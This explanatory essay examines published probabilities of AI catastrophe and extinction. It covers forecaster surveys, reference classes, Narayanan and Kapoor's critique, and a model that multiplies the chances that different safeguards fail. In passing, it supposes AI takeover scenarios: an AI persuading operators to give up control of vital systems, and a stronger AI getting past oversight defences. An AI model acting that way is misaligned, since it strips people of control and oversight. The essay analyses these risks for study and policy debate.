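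Christiano had been more precise in *My views on "doom"*, a blog post from April 2023. He gave three probabilities, each of which could be called his P(doom): 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of someone building powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years.

Company heads and senior scientists gave figures before 2026. In 2023 Bengio put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. Both figures appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes halting the race to build superintelligence. Neither is a probability of extinction, since civilisation could suffer a catastrophe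 that most people survive.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are separate from forecasts of disaster, although news reports often mix them. In November 2026 the website Digg reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. That is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and many people who expect AGI soon look forward to it. Someone who agreed with Legg's 65% and gave a 10% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by then would put the risk of catastrophe from AGI arriving that early at 6.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute also separates the two questions, and reports the panel's forecasts of arrival dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

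### How much of the difference comes from the questions?

The table lists the main figures, along with estimates from 59 people surveyed before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on extinction risks. The survey question covered disasters from any cause, not only AI.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% |
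| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 100 years | 5% (median), 14.4% (mean) |
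| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | By 2100 | 25% (median), 34% (mean) |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | By 2100 | about 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% |
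| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction from AI | 10 years | over 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction from AI | Not stated | about 50% |
| Williams, 2026, if nobody regulates or slows AI | Extinction from AI | 3 years | 70% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | 3 years | "high risk" |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes part of the spread in such estimates to different definitions of doom and different assumptions about how AI will develop. The surveys give some idea of how large these effects are. In 2022 the AI experts rated a catastrophe four times as likely as extinction. In 2026 the panel's estimate for 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and its rapid-progress estimate was ten times as high for 2100 as for 2030. These differences multiply to a factor of 200, so two people with much the same view of AI could publish figures as far apart as 0.05% and 10%.

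The attendees' answers could depend heavily on what they meant by "disempowerment". Of two who answered the same question, one put extinction itself below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and that this might not make the future bad. The other counted an outcome as disempowerment only if few human values survived.

But differences between the questions explain only part of the disagreement. The tournament gave both groups the same definitions and deadline, and their estimates of extinction risk still differed eightfold. Hubinger's figure is also higher than the expert panel's 5% for 2050 with rapid progress, although it covers a much worse outcome and a much shorter period. Field found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety research, and suggests that differences in familiarity explain some of the disagreement. Understanding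 the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

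## How far can these probabilities be trusted?

A published probability of extinction from AI could easily be ten times too high or too low. Estimates based on the history of invention range from almost zero to about 6%, depending on which inventions one counts. Multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails gives results from one in 10,000 to two in three. Forecasters' track records don't show which estimate is right either, because the most accurate forecasters hold views on extinction similar to everyone else's. Rough odds can still be good enough for some decisions, since a cheap precaution may be worth taking whether the risk is 0.4% or 3%.

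### Counting past inventions

No invention has yet caused human extinction. The rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, can be used to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the rule puts its probability in the next case at 1/(n + 2). Laplace assumed that, before seeing any cases, every rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely. The rule therefore gives 1/2 when there are no cases, and each case without the event lowers the figure.

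Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey listed 24 general-purpose technologies. None of them wiped out humanity, so the rule gives a 1/26 chance, or about 4%, that the next one will. But the United States has granted more than 12 million patents, and no patented invention has caused human extinction either, so counting patents gives about one in 12 million. Both calculations are correct, but they use different reference classes, the sets of past cases with which one groups the new case. The estimate depends on whether one thinks AI is more like electricity or the average patented invention, usually a minor improvement, and the rule can't settle that.

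A record with no extinctions is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each of the 24 technologies had had a 17% chance of killing everyone, people would still have had about a 1% chance of surviving all of them. And, as with the particle colliders, only survivors can count the cases. Suppose 1,000 planets each invent 24 technologies, and each technology has a 10% chance of wiping out the inhabitants. About 80 planets survive (1,000 × 0.9^24). Historians on those planets count 24 technologies and no extinctions and calculate a risk of 4%, just as historians on safe planets do. Counting smaller disasters, which leave survivors, avoids this problem but requires guessing how often a small disaster would grow into an extinction.

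The most thorough attempt to use reference classes for AI is Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), which collects dozens of past frequencies that might indicate the chance of extinction within 50 years of the arrival of superhuman AI. The table shows the range for each class and an average weighted toward the frequencies Freitas-Groff found more convincing.

| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted average |
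|---|---|---|---|
| New, more intelligent species | Other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that could have looked threatening | Human extinctions (none so far) | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | Almost 0–59% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Harmful incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids, pandemics and other known threats | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

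For the inventions, Freitas-Groff used a variant of Laplace's rule, 1/(2n + 2), which gives more initial weight to rates near 0 and 100%. This variant roughly halves the probability, so the 24 general-purpose technologies would give 2% instead of 4%. The low end of the range, 0.6%, comes from counting about 80 threatening inventions, and the high end comes from counting about seven.

The choice of which group to average over matters even more for species, where the same extinctions can support very different estimates. About half of all species of large animals went extinct soon after humans arrived, which suggests a risk of 50%. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and the others seem to have caused no extinctions, so the average great ape species caused a loss of about 6%. The average across all 450 primate species is 0.1%.

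Freitas-Groff combined the classes in several ways and got results ranging from one in 10,000 to one in six, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. That range is far too wide to serve as an estimate, and Freitas-Groff calls the work a rough starting point. It is more useful for showing what someone has to believe to defend a given figure. To defend a risk of 10% or more, a person has to rely mostly on what humans did to other animals, and to defend 0.01%, they have to treat AI much like an asteroid. The classes also suggest that humans are much more likely to lose power than to die out. Freitas-Groff estimated, by analogy with new species, governments and companies, that AI would on average come to control 16 to 26% of the resources people now control.

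### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these classes is evidence about whether someone can build a superintelligent machine or would lose control of it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past frequencies, a theory that others have reason to trust, or a record of good forecasts. In their view, forecasts of extinction from AI have none of this support.

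Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests everywhere. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts, they found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. For example, an AI might talk operators into giving up control of vital systems, or cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%, nearly a fiftyfold range.

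They argue that a good forecasting record in other fields adds little credibility to these estimates, because nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such numbers. In their view, a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons that they can examine, and people can't examine an expert's feeling that the probability is 10%.

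The most practical reply is that a government can't avoid acting on some estimate of the odds. Suppose it would pay $100 trillion to prevent a catastrophe that was otherwise certain to happen, and a safeguard that costs $10 billion would halve the risk. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 0.02% (0.02% × ½ × $100 trillion = $10 billion). A government that refuses to buy it is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no one has written down a number. The tournament's superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.38% and its AI experts at 3%, and either estimate would justify buying the safeguard. If a pause in AI development also halved the risk but cost $500 billion, it would be worth it only if the risk were above 1%, so the experts' estimate would justify it and the superforecasters' would not. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive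 measures, which are the ones they most want to prevent.

Even this calculation requires knowing the assumptions behind a forecast. A reader of the essay commented that an astronomer can give the odds of an asteroid strike assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. A forecast of 3% may already account for the safeguard that the government is thinking of buying.

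An official who calls the danger speculative and does nothing is also relying on a guess about the odds, but because the guess is unstated, nobody can compare it with other people's or score it later. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), by a product manager at Metaculus, defends published probabilities as a way to hold forecasters to account. Vague words also hide disagreement, as the phrase "serious possibility" did among intelligence analysts in 1951.

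Putting a number on the risk still leaves some vagueness, because people disagree about which numbers are optimistic. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Another commenter on their essay reasonably asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They answer in part that whoever wants to limit freedom has to supply the evidence. But that principle only decides who should win when the evidence is poor, and people who fear a catastrophe could fairly propose the opposite one. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure of 10% has no authority of its own, but it doesn't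 follow that governments should act as if the figure were close to zero.

### Multiplying the ways to survive

A forecaster who has no past cases to count can instead break the question into smaller ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive AI. Scientists might never manage to build a dangerously powerful system. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that leave people alone. Or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would do harm. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

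P(destruction) = P(science succeeds) × P(no ban, if science succeeds) × P(harmful goals, if there is also no ban) × P(oversight fails, if everything else has failed)

If each way has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The table gives some of their other examples.

| Chance that each way works | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in good AI goals | Pessimist |
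|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fails | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Harmless goals | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of meaningful control over one's own life, all over a few thousand years, so their 5% can't be compared directly with forecasts for 2100. The result also depends on how finely they divide the question. For example, adding a fifth way to survive, with a 50% chance of working, would halve the moderate optimist's risk to about 3%.

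The most serious difficulty is that the four ways can fail for the same reason, like the pumps and backups in the Reactor Safety Study. Suppose the world is equally likely to be a lucky one, where each way has a 90% chance of working, or an unlucky one, where each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers each way separately will give it a 50% chance of failing, and multiply to get a 6.25% chance that all four fail. But the true chance is 33%, more than five times as high, because it is the average of 0.01% in the lucky world and 66% in the unlucky one.

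The formula is still correct, because it uses the chance that each way fails given that the earlier ones have failed. In the example, those chances rise from 50% to 82%, 89% and 90%, because each failure makes it more likely that the world is the unlucky one. People find these chances hard to work out in their heads and are tempted to enter 50% four times, as the moderate optimist may have done.

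Dependence can also lower the risk. If oversight fails and causes a serious accident, governments might be frightened into banning further research. Cappelen and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same defences.

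Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when the chances being multiplied are this uncertain, and presents a range of possible risks along with a best estimate of about 1.6%. In the example above, the risk is either 66% or almost nothing, and 33% is only the average. This distinction is useful, especially if research could reveal which figure is right. But a government that has to decide before finding out should still use the average, because the risk might be 66%.

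### Scoring the forecasters

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The tournament's superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, which scores (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. Its experts had given it 8.6%, which scores 0.84. Both scores are very bad, though even a good forecaster can score badly on a single question.

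Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by 2025, including the one about the Olympiad. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) shows that both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on three standard tests. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results AI achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
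| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on AI, but the other results don't suggest that they are also more likely to be right about extinction. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all the questions, because both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. For 2024, the median expert forecast that machines would remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and the median superforecaster forecast 320,000, but the true figure was 10,000. The experts may simply expect more change of every kind. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a formula that just continued the existing trend.

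The organisers hoped to learn whether the most accurate forecasters gave higher or lower odds of extinction, but they found almost no relation between accuracy and those odds. This leaves open who is right. The result is not very surprising, because a test score measures how quickly AI improves, not what a powerful AI would do.

Faster progress should still move some forecasts. Suppose a superforecaster gave a 30% chance to very powerful AI by 2100 and a 1% chance to extinction if it arrived, which makes the overall chance of extinction 0.3%. Raising the first figure to 90% would triple the overall chance to 0.9%, but however fast progress is, the overall chance can't exceed 1% unless the forecaster also raises the second figure. Superforecasters and experts already largely agree on the first figure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median superforecaster and the median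 expert each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts that professional forecasters in a 2021 contest expected too little progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and forecasters made the same mistake in a follow-up for 2023. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey in April and May 2026, the median expert forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR put a new model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less,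 while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines forecasts by 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter about AI. Three-quarters of the 421 gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would turn out extremely badly. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on most tests of AI ability. For example, they expected a score of 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best system got 40.7%. They were less accurate about AI's effects on the world, expecting about half the revenue that the leading companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. Extinction is also a question about AI's effects on the world, so their accuracy on the tests gives little reason to trust their forecasts of it.

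Ordinary forecasts, taken together, are reasonably reliable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions. Events generally happened about as often as forecasters had expected, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. Long-range forecasts about AI have a much poorer record. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 old predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed.

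Scoring is also a very poor way to detect exaggerated small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, but saying 1% about something that doesn't happen adds only 0.0001 to a Brier score. They calculate that showing which forecaster was better would take about a trillion forecasts. Their figure assumes that the two forecast different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the difference in accuracy does. If both forecast the same events, roughly 80,000 would be enough, though few people make even a thousand.

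AI systems could answer that many questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest in which ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best AI forecasters, but by too little to rule out chance. A large enough test could show whether such systems exaggerate small risks on everyday subjects. Nobody yet knows how well their skill carries over to unusual questions such as extinction.

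### Should fast adoption change the odds?

How quickly people adopted ChatGPT is, by itself, almost no evidence about extinction. It would be evidence of catastrophe only if fast adoption were more likely if AI were going to end in catastrophe than if it weren't. ChatGPT spread quickly because it cost little and people already had the equipment to use it, which would be true in either case. Even someone who thought fast adoption was 1.2 times as likely if catastrophe was coming should raise their probability of catastrophe only from 5% to about 6%.

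Adoption can affect the risk itself, mainly because customers' payments help to fund the next, more capable models. Epoch AI estimates that the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion a year later. The effect depends on how much companies and heavy users pay, because millions more people using a free chatbot would add costs and little income.

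Money also increases rivalry. Nearly every country would have to agree to a ban on the most powerful AI, and each gives up more by agreeing when its firms depend on the technology. Wide use could also make a dangerous system harder to switch off, because hospitals, banks and armies might rely on it. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of AI systems, none cleverer than a person, running much of the economy and controlling weapons, and argue that they could threaten humanity through numbers alone.

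Wide use can also lower the risk by revealing faults while systems are still fairly weak and by giving voters their own experience of AI, which so far has not made them less worried. Suppose the moderate optimist decides that money and rivalry have cut the chance of a ban from 50% to 30%, which raises the risk from 6.25% to 8.75%. If wide use has also raised the chance that oversight works from 50% to 60%, the risk falls to 7%. These inputs are invented, but changes of this size are small compared with the disagreement between forecasters. Anyone who had already expected AI to attract a lot of money should change their estimate even less.
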